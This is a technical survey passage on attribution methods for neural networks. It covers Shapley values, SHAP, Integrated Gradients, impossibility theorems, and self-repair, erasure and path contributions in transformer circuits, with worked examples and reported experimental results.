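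Dixit and colleagues also studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers, each containing eight alternative feed-forward blocks called experts. Its 256 experts have about $10^{77}$ on/off combinations, so the Shapley values have to be estimated from a tiny sample. One expert in the first layer dominated all the tasks. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in its layer made no significant difference.

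The scores depended on the task, as Lewontin would have expected. Experts in the middle layers contributed a great deal to arithmetic but very little to naming capital cities. In layers 0 to 5, the same experts tended to score highly on every task, but in later layers the scores differed much more between kinds of task.

Such scores can still be useful on related tasks. Dixit and colleagues used scores from plain arithmetic to choose which experts to remove while the model solved school math word problems, on which it was normally about 65% accurate. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-scoring expert reduced it by about as much. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. Oftedal doubts whether local results carry over to other environments, but this is easier to settle for a network because an analyst can test it directly.

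## Attributing one prediction to input features

When a model rejects a loan application, the applicant wants an explanation of that decision, not of how the model's outputs vary across all applicants. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two widely used methods, divide a single output among input features, giving scores that add up to a known total. Even when the scores are exact, increasing a feature with a positive score may not raise the output further, though people often assume it will and read the scores as advice.

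### The Shapley value and SHAP

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input and $d$ the number of features. Let $v(S)$ stand for the output when only the features in the group $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

SHAP uses the same weights as LMG, but it divides a single prediction among the features, while LMG divides the $R^2$ for a whole dataset. In SHAP, $v(S)$ is the mean output when the features in $S$ are held fixed and the others vary.

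An example is an AND gate whose two components are each independently on half the time, with an input where both are on. The mean output is 1/4 when neither component is known, 1/2 when one is known to be on, and 1 when both are. The first component revealed therefore adds 1/4 and the second adds 1/2, so averaging over the two orders gives each component a score of 3/8. The scores add up to 3/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the mean of 1/4.

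*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) sets out the axioms that single out this rule. Features that always contribute equally must get equal scores, a feature that never contributes must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two value functions must be the sums of the separate scores. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three and divides the whole total. Without the third axiom, a rule could split the total equally among all the features that have any effect.

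### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input $x'$, moves in a straight line to $x$, and averages each feature's slope on the way:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

For $f = x_1 x_2^2$, with an input of (1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), the slopes at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the reference to the input are $\alpha^2$ for $x_1$ and $2\alpha^2$ for $x_2$. Integrated gradients averages these slopes along the path, which gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3. Shapley values with the same reference are 1/2 and 1/2, because the output stays at zero until both features have changed. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, the total change in the output.

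Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, infer that the methods cannot all be formal versions of one intuitive idea of importance. They contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions proved equivalent. Their argument allows that each method measures something narrower, in which case the user has to know what that method measures.

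SHAP and Integrated Gradients do share two properties. Completeness requires that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its reference:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)],$$

where $X$ is drawn from the reference distribution, which may be a single input. Integrated Gradients satisfies this only if the model is smooth enough, for example if its slopes are continuous. Linearity, in the form used below, concerns models that are sums of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Each feature must get the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. For such models the two properties fix every score at

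$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)].$$

### Removing a feature that is correlated with others

To calculate $v(S)$, an analyst has to decide how the features outside $S$ vary. Conditional removal draws them from cases that match the known features, and interventional removal draws them without regard to the known features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

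Here $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. Interventional and conditional removal agree when the features are independent. Suppose instead that $f = x_1$ and that both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier regression example. At the input (1, 1), interventional removal gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Under conditional removal, the expected output given only $x_2 = 1$ is 0.8. So $x_2$ contributes 0.8 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. Its score is the average, 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for $x_1$.

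Conditional removal thus gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues explain that some researchers want this because it can expose a model that discriminates through a stand-in for a protected attribute. Others consider it a paradox.

The scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. In the earlier AND gate example, adding a third feature, C, that always equals B raises A's score under conditional removal from 3/8 to 5/12 and lowers B's from 3/8 to 1/6. C also gets 1/6, so B and C together get 1/3, less than B had alone. If B is a person's ethnicity and C is a postcode that matches it perfectly, two audits of the same decisions can give different scores for ethnicity because only one lists the postcode.

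Interventional removal avoids crediting unused features but feeds the model impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which a third feature is always the product of the other two. If an applicant has $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, then $x_3$ must be 6, but interventional removal replaces the 6 with another applicant's value. The training data contains no such case, yet the model's output for it still counts towards the score. In 2020 Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair.

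The original definition of SHAP is conditional, but KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating it, samples the missing features interventionally. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes guaranteed bounds on the exact SHAP scores for neural networks, treats the interventional version as standard.

### Scores read as advice

Kumar and colleagues also found a problem that arises even without correlated features. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, where the features are independent and each has a mean of zero. If only one feature is known, the expected output is still zero, so the two always get equal scores. At the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to $x_2$ would double the output, while adding 0.1 to $x_1$ would raise it by only 1%.

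They also consider a model with a single feature, $f = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in the population. The mean output is 0 and someone with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so their score for $x$ is 2. This output is the maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it, but the person might conclude from the score that a higher $x$ would be better still.

Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing an outcome among its causes conflicts with how people explain it. Suppose that a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. If the beetle has both, people tend to cite the temperature, because only one of the mutations was needed. The conflict is milder than Kumar and colleagues suggest. Compared with a baseline where all three causes are absent, the Shapley value of the temperature is 2/3 and that of each mutation is 1/6, so the temperature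 still ranks first. But the scores don't show that removing either mutation alone would change nothing.

Two papers define relevance logically, counting a feature as relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions in which an irrelevant feature scores higher than a relevant one.

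In an OR gate, an irrelevant feature can get a non-zero score. If A is on and B is off, A alone guarantees the output of 1, so B is irrelevant. If each feature is on half the time, B still gets a score of −1/8, because someone who did not yet know A would lower their estimate of the output on learning that B was off. The score is correct as an average over states of knowledge, but it does not mean that B's being off lowered the actual output.

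Kumar and colleagues also cite two user studies. In one, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represented but still relied on them when deciding whether a model was ready for use. The other found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

### Randomisation tests

A much weaker requirement is that an explanation depend on the network at all. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested this for saliency maps, which shade the pixels of an image according to their scores. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, and trained networks on shuffled labels, to see whether the maps changed. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, these tests showed that some methods for images depended on neither the model nor the data.

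One method with known faults multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and tends to trace edges in the picture whatever the network does. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows that other methods may inherit such faults. Suppose a method is complete and linear, gives zero to features without any effect, and changes little when the model changes little. Its scores must then equal

$$\nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder},$$

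where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The size of the remainder is at most a constant times the model's greatest curvature. For a nearly linear model, all such methods therefore give nearly the same scores.

The result constrains strongly curved models much less. For $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$ with a reference of 0, the gradient term is 1 and the score is 0, so the remainder is as large as the gradient term. The paper extends the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks where their linear pieces meet. But the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing becomes finer, so the bound by itself guarantees little for the original network.

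### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether complete and linear scores can show how a model behaves near an input, that is, whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when one feature changes by at most $\delta$ and the others stay fixed. Researchers use scores to answer such questions. In a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, for example, they took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the measured benefit.

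The theorem frames the question as a test between two candidate behaviours, such as "falling" and "rising". The user sees all the scores for one input and decides which behaviour the model has. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, across rising models, that the user correctly identifies the model as rising. Specificity is the corresponding probability for falling models.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that the reference distribution sometimes takes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow either candidate behaviour within that range and straight lines outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions.

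Under these assumptions, a model can have any local behaviour together with any score. The two models below each have one feature, and they have opposite slopes at the input $x = 0$. The range of interest is from −0.2 to 0.2, and the reference distribution is uniform from −1 to 1.

| Value of $x$ | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.2 | $-0.2$ | $0.2$ |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | $x$ | $-x$ |
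| 0.2 to 1 | $0.2 + b(x - 0.2)$ | $-0.2 + b(x - 0.2)$ |

Both models output 0 at the input and have a mean output of $0.16b$, so completeness gives both a score of $-0.16b$. The score is 1 when $b = -6.25$, −1 when $b = 6.25$, and 0 when $b = 0$. The slope $b$ applies only outside the range of interest, so changing it can produce any score without affecting the behaviour the user is asking about.

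A user who sees only the score must answer "rising" with the same probability $t$ for both models. Sensitivity is then at most $t$ and specificity at most $1 - t$, so

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin instead of using the scores would also give a total of 1. Narrowing the range does not help, because the score still depends on the model's behaviour far outside it. The gradient can answer the question when the range is small enough, but it may fail for larger changes.

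### A negative score with a positive slope

The models in the proof have sharp bends, but attribution scores can mislead in the same way for an ordinary quadratic. Suppose we explain the output of $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$ relative to a distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The output is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the mean output is $0.6 - 0 = 0.6$, so completeness requires a score of −0.6. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $2 \times 1 - 1 = +1$, so increasing $x$ slightly raises the output. At $x = 1.1$, for example, the output is 0.11.

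The score correctly shows that the output is 0.6 below average, but this does not imply that reducing $x$ would raise the output. Reducing $x$ to 0.9 lowers it to −0.09.

Bilodeau and colleagues studied a family of such functions, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For the quadratic case and the reference distribution above, the score is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of draws. This family is too simple to satisfy the theorem's second assumption, so misleading signs can occur even without a rich class of models.

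### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether training rarely produces models in which the score misleads. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks from different random starting points and explained each network's predictions on 20 test examples.

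The experiments included two tasks. In the recourse task, the user had to say whether increasing or decreasing a feature by up to 10% of its range would give the higher average output. In the spurious-feature task, the user had to say whether such changes made the output vary more than in 80% of comparison cases. For each attribution method, the experiments tested 40 cut-off scores and compared the resulting answers with the network's actual outputs.

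SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with zero, but a user could not have known this in advance. Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over nearby inputs) and LIME, all local methods, did much better than guessing on some of the tables. They still failed in many cases, and every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tables were simpler, which made their gradients a better guide to the effects of larger changes to the input.

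The tasks favoured local methods because both concern small changes around the input. The image results are also weaker evidence against SHAP than the table results, because the tasks were about single pixels but the experimenters, to save computation, used a version of SHAP that hides groups of pixels together.

### How far the theorem reaches

The bound describes the worst case over a rich class of models, so scores may still be better than guessing for some networks. It does not apply to linear models, and complete and linear scores can reveal how those models behave. The proof covers interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

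The theorem also concerns features that can change by small amounts. A word that is either present or deleted has no nearby values, so the theorem does not directly cover attributions computed by deleting words.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering well-defined questions about local behaviour by running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether increasing the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. Three extra runs, with increases evenly spaced up to 0.05, are enough to check. If all three outputs equal the original, the output changes by less than 0.01 throughout that range. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect such a change more than 90% of the time when ten features change together. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features,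 and the guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the output can change.

### Classes of models in which a score is informative

Later work has examined when an explanation does narrow down the possible models. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the functions in some class that give the observed output at $x$, then keep only those that would also receive the observed explanation. They count the explanation as informative if the remaining functions are less able than the starting set to fit random labels at other points. The table shows some of their results.

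| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions with bounded outputs; linear functions with tiny, steep wiggles | linear functions with bounded coefficients; functions with bounded, slowly changing gradients |
| Interventional SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | decision trees up to a fixed depth |

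SHAP fails for deep trees even though it averages over much of the input space. Its scores at $x$ depend only on the mean output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x$. A deep tree can fit any sample of other points using regions small enough to exclude every point that shares a feature value with $x$.

The positive results are limited too. The definition requires the remaining functions to be less able to fit random labels, but it sets no minimum reduction, so an informative explanation may still reveal very little. ReLU networks also violate the condition of slowly changing gradients wherever two linear pieces meet. As a partial remedy, Günther and colleagues propose reporting the gradient together with a radius within which it is known to change slowly. For functions with bounded gradients, this combination is always informative.

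*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated and many equally good models rely on different ones, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging the scores over $M$ models makes them more stable, since their variance falls in proportion to $1/M$, but loses completeness within groups of correlated features. Because the average describes a collection of models, it cannot show which of the correlated features one particular network uses.

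Günther and colleagues' result on sums of one-feature trees is surprising because SHAP is exactly right about such models. Each score equals the feature's own contribution minus the mean of that contribution. But one score gives the contribution at only one value of the feature. Scores at many inputs show how the contribution changes. For $f(x) = x^2 - x$, the score rises from −0.6 at $x = 1$ to −0.49 at $x = 1.1$, which shows the positive slope that the first score alone does not show. The model's outputs at those two inputs, 0 and 0.11, also show it, without any attribution.

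## Attributing an output to layers, heads and neurons

A transformer's logits are a sum of terms, one for each component that wrote to the residual stream, so an analyst can divide a logit among layers, heads or neurons after a single run. But removing a component can change the logit by an amount very different from that component's term.

### Direct contribution and total effect

Let $c$ be the vector that a component writes at the last token of the prompt, and $w_t$ the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$. The model divides the stream by a rescaling factor $\sigma$, which grows with the size of the stream. With $\sigma$ held fixed, the component's direct contribution to the logit of $t$ is

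$$\frac{w_t \cdot c}{\sigma}.$$

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. Suppose $c = (2, 1)$, $\sigma = 2$, and the rows are $(3, 0)$ for "Rome" and $(1, 2)$ for "Paris". The component then adds 3 to the "Rome" logit and 2 to the "Paris" logit, so it widens the gap between them by only 1.

Measuring the total effect takes another run, in which the experimenter ablates or patches the component and lets all later components respond. In an invented example, a head adds 3 units to the "Rome" logit. When the experimenter removes it, later heads add 2.5 units more than they did before, so the logit falls by only 0.5. The head has a direct contribution of 3 and a total effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the difference self-repair:

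$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution} = -0.5 - (-3) = 2.5.$$

Both numbers are right. The 3 describes the run in which nobody removed the head, and the 0.5 predicts what happens when somebody does.

The total effect can also be larger than the direct contribution. A head at the position of "Colosseum" may be necessary for the model to answer, but its direct contribution to the prediction at the end of the prompt is zero, because its output can only get there through a later attention head.

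McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use two toy models to show how a component can have a large direct contribution but a total effect of zero. In both, the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component's contribution, normally equal to some input $u$, and $f$ is the contribution of a later part. In the first model, $f = -x$, so the later part erases whatever the component wrote and $y$ is always 0. In the second, the later part is a backup, with $f = 0$ while $x$ is intact and $f = u$ when $x$ is removed, so $y$ is always $u$. The component has the same direct contribution and the same total effect in both models, but its contribution survives to the output only in the second.

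### Redundant components

Suppose two heads feed a logic gate and both are on. If the gate is an OR, each head has a total effect of zero. If it is an AND, each head has a total effect of 100% of the output, so the two effects add up to 200%.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats the OR case as an instance of what philosophers call overdetermination. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break. Most experiments on neural networks use this test of causation. Mueller argues that they therefore systematically miss redundant components, and may miss some kinds of feature more than others if networks store those kinds more redundantly.

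One recommendation, which extends a suggestion by Heimersheim and Nanda, is to switch components on as well as off. If both inputs to an OR gate are initially off, switching on either one produces the output, so this test reveals both. Switching on just one input to an AND gate doesn't produce the output, so the test misses both inputs, but removing either one when both are on stops the output. An analyst who keeps every component that passes either test will identify the inputs to both gates.

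A backup that acts only when the main component fails is a case of preemption, like Watson waiting to fire if Holmes does not. Mueller says that ablation finds the main component but not the backup, which is true only if the backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup, removing the main component would not change the output, so ablation would miss both. An experimenter who already knows the main components can remove them and search again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this approach to find components that become important only after the main circuit is removed.

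With true overdetermination, the experimenter doesn't know which components to remove together. Testing every set of components is impossible, so Mueller suggests greedy searches that build up a set one component at a time. But if a greedy search starts from single removals, it has no basis for choosing the first component of an OR gate, because removing either input alone has no effect. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He notes that the effects of several components that push towards the same output usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

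### Chains of dependence

A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C, although a circuit diagram can suggest otherwise. Mueller gives a standard example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without any boulder.

An OR gate can have the same structure. If its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, its output is $d = a + b - ab$. Suppose that a component $c$ computes the product $ab$, and that both inputs are on. Switching $a$ off changes $c$ from 1 to 0, which alone would raise the output from 1 to 2. But the output also loses 1 through the direct route from $a$, so it stays at 1.

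Dependence carries through a chain from A to B to C if every route from A to C passes through B and A can bring about every value of B. Mueller thinks single neurons, heads or learned feature directions will rarely meet this condition, because many other routes bypass them. The whole residual stream after a layer might meet it, but it is too large to interpret.

A circuit that includes only components that change the final output may leave out the steps that produced an important intermediate result. Including every component that affects a later one avoids this, but makes the circuit too large to read.

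Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list with "4" after seeing items 1, 2 and 3. Samuel Marks and colleagues had traced this behaviour to two mechanisms, a general one that finds the next item in a sequence and another that copies patterns from earlier in the text. In their circuit, a feature for succession appeared in layer 3 with nothing leading into it. Mueller reran their method using that feature's activation as the target instead of the difference between two logits.

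The new circuit contained steps that the old one lacked. Features in layer 0 detected particular numbers, features in layer 1 detected sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detected increasing sequences. In another chain, features for commas led to features for comma-separated lists of numbers. The result also supported a narrower description of the layer 3 feature, which seemed to respond mainly to numerical succession.

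The case shows that the choice of output can hide a mechanism's early steps. Those steps may still have affected the final logits, but too weakly for the original method to keep them. Mueller calls the case an anecdote, and he labelled the features by hand. His circuit also included features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts.

### How much of the loss a network repairs

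McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct contribution and total effect in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They found the direct contributions by dividing the logit of the model's top prediction among the layers. They measured total effects by ablating one layer at a time, replacing its output with that layer's output on other prompts.

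For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. This was unexpected, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. On one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more after attention layer 18 was removed. Late feed-forward blocks normally lowered the logit of the top prediction, but they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

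At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, which means the compensation was predictable but not necessarily complete. The slope of the line gives the share of the direct contribution that was restored, and it was below 1 at every layer after the 13th.

Self-repair does not require dropout, which randomly disables units during training, because the Chinchilla model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout. An earlier study of GPT-2 small had suggested that dropout leads networks to develop backup components.

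Rushing and Nanda tested single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Using a million tokens from Pythia-1B's training data, they found self-repair in many of the model's later heads. They found the same in models of several other sizes and families. But the self-repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Removing a head with a positive direct contribution sometimes raised the logit of the correct token.

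They argue that incomplete repair, where the network partly makes up for the loss of a component, does limited harm to the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank highest even if repair greatly reduces their measured effects. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or left out, because the network may make up for the loss of one more than another with an equal direct contribution.

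### Sources of self-repair

Some repair needs no response from any later head or neuron. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. The model then divides by a smaller factor, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If $S$ is the factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, and nothing else changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

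Suppose a logit is 15 and one head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If the removal also makes the scaling factor 2% smaller, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02, the remaining 14.5 becomes about 14.79. The logit falls by only 0.21 because rescaling restores 0.29. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they consider the figure rough.

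Another source of self-repair is a later neuron that erases part of a head's output, because removing the head also removes the erasure. Suppose that a head adds 1 unit to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head then lowers the logit by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In over 40% of cases in one test on Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct contribution. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of tokens, so there was no fixed set of repair neurons.

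Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, turned these observations into an exact account of where the lost contribution goes. Their prompts resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and they measured the margin of "Mary" over "John". They removed heads that retrieve the right name. Other heads, known as copy-suppression heads, normally push that name's logit down. The fall in the margin is

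$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, $R$ the suppression that disappears, $B$ the net change in all other components and $N$ the effect of rescaling. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair came to 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of it and the other components supplied 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for rescaling.

They then compared six Pythia models of different sizes by removing enough retrieval heads from each to take away a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The table shows the smallest and largest models.

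| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression before the ablation, in logits | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Direct contribution removed, in logits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share still missing after suppression weakens | 27% | nearly 90% |
| Final change in the margin, in logits | +0.05 | −0.38 |

The same direct contribution can have almost no total effect in one model and a large one in another. A difference in scale does not explain this, since both intact models had a margin of roughly 4 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models first favour the right name too strongly and then correct themselves, which would leave more suppression to release. Measurements during training fit that idea but do not establish it. The comparison covers only one kind of prompt.

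Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They studied four language models judging statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the margin between the two answers. Instead of deleting these neurons, the experiment moved their activations in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. If $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value, the contribution of a later unit followed

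$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the units with negative slopes are counterweights that already oppose the main neurons in the intact model, and that ablation only removes this opposition.

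The straight lines are good evidence against a backup that switches on only when the signal falls below some level. But a negative slope alone does not show that a unit opposes the answer, because the equation covers backups as well as counterweights. For example, with $\text{own} = 3$ and $\gamma = -1$, a unit contributes 2 in the intact model and 3 at the halfway point, so it supports the answer at both points, and more strongly when the main neuron weakens.

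Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the repair in this experiment. Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of the direct contribution and comes from replacing whole heads, so the two figures do not conflict. Moving a neuron to its value on a similar statement does not necessarily shrink the stream. Ahmad and colleagues tested one task and chose the later units because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ for other tasks or units.

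### Erased contributions

Erasure also distorts attributions made without ablation. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix, which assumes the output stays in the residual stream until the end. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that later layers mostly erase the output of head 2 in layer 0 of GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer.

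To measure how much of a vector $\mathbf{b}$ is present in another vector $\mathbf{a}$, they used the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2}.$$

For the head's output in the stream, this ratio was about 1 until the end of layer 1, and the attention heads of layer 2 reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the original output. When the experimenters subtracted the early head's output from what these six heads copied, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the early head, not writing the opposite by coincidence.

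The early head's scores tended to cancel those of the erasing heads. Across predictions on 30 text samples, their direct contributions to the gap between the two likeliest tokens had a correlation of −0.70. Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which the early head seemed to help. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head had a sizeable positive score for "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score hardly changed. Four other heads with high scores on these prompts lost much of their apparent contribution when their inputs were replaced in the same way.

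The head's output always favoured "bottom", so the head was not using the cupboard to predict that word. Later heads erased most of this effect. The attribution was still arithmetically correct, because the erasing heads had negative scores, but anyone who looked only at the highest positive scores would have misread the head's role. The head may instead write information that components in layers 0 and 1 use before it is erased, which the final sum cannot show. Janiak and colleagues studied only one head in one small model. They recommend trying prompts with different right answers and adding activation patching, which includes how later components respond.

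### Contributions of whole paths

A component's score can also be small because it helps the output through one route and harms it through another. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, give every route its own score. They do this by extending Integrated Gradients. For a path through units $i_0, i_1, \ldots, i_L$ with activations $A$, the score is

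$$C_{i_0, \ldots, i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_{i_L}}{\partial A_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_{i_1}}{\partial A_{i_0}}\,\frac{\partial A_{i_0}}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. Each fraction is the slope of one unit with respect to the unit before it. By the chain rule, the scores of all paths add up to the difference between the output and its reference. Adding up the paths that start at one input gives that input's Integrated Gradients score, and adding up those that pass through a neuron gives a score for the neuron.

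Their toy example is $d = a + b - ab$, with $c$ again computing the product. They describe it as a continuous approximation to XOR, although for inputs of 0 and 1 it is exactly OR. With a reference of zero, the direct path from $a$ has a score of $a$. On the path through $c$, the slope of $d$ with respect to $c$ is −1, the slope of $c$ with respect to $a$ is $\alpha b$, and $a$ grows at a constant rate, so the score is

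$$\int_0^1 (-1)(\alpha b)(a)\,d\alpha = -\tfrac12 ab.$$

At $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the two routes from $a$ contribute 1 and −1, so the total score of $a$ is zero. Both routes are active, but the zero score could suggest that $a$ does nothing. The table compares the path scores with two patching experiments. One experiment sets a single path to the reference and leaves the rest unchanged, while the other leaves a single path unchanged and sets the rest to the reference.

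| Path | Path contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b \to d$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $a \to c \to d$ | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| $b \to c \to d$ | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The output is 1, and only the path contributions add up to it. Removing one path at a time counts the product twice, for the same reason that single removals counted an AND gate's output twice, and keeping only one path never counts it. In this example the path contributions equal the Shapley values of the paths, but that isn't true of every network.

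Liu and colleagues looked for such cancellation in a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They chose a neuron in the first hidden layer that was active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the logit for "3". Its signal can reach that logit through $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ paths. The positive and negative paths were both strong and almost cancelled. Their totals were similar in size to those for other logits on which the neuron had a large net effect. A score for the whole neuron cannot distinguish this case from one in which all the paths are weak.

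They had picked this neuron because it was active without contributing much, so they also examined the other neurons in its layer, for every combination of digit and logit. For each neuron, they summed the absolute values of its contributions and divided by the absolute value of the net contribution. This ratio was about three times as large for full paths as for the neuron's separate connections to the next layer. Networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly the same distribution. The ratio could not have been smaller for full paths, because splitting a sum more finely never reduces the total size of its parts, but the threefold increase is an observation about these networks and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

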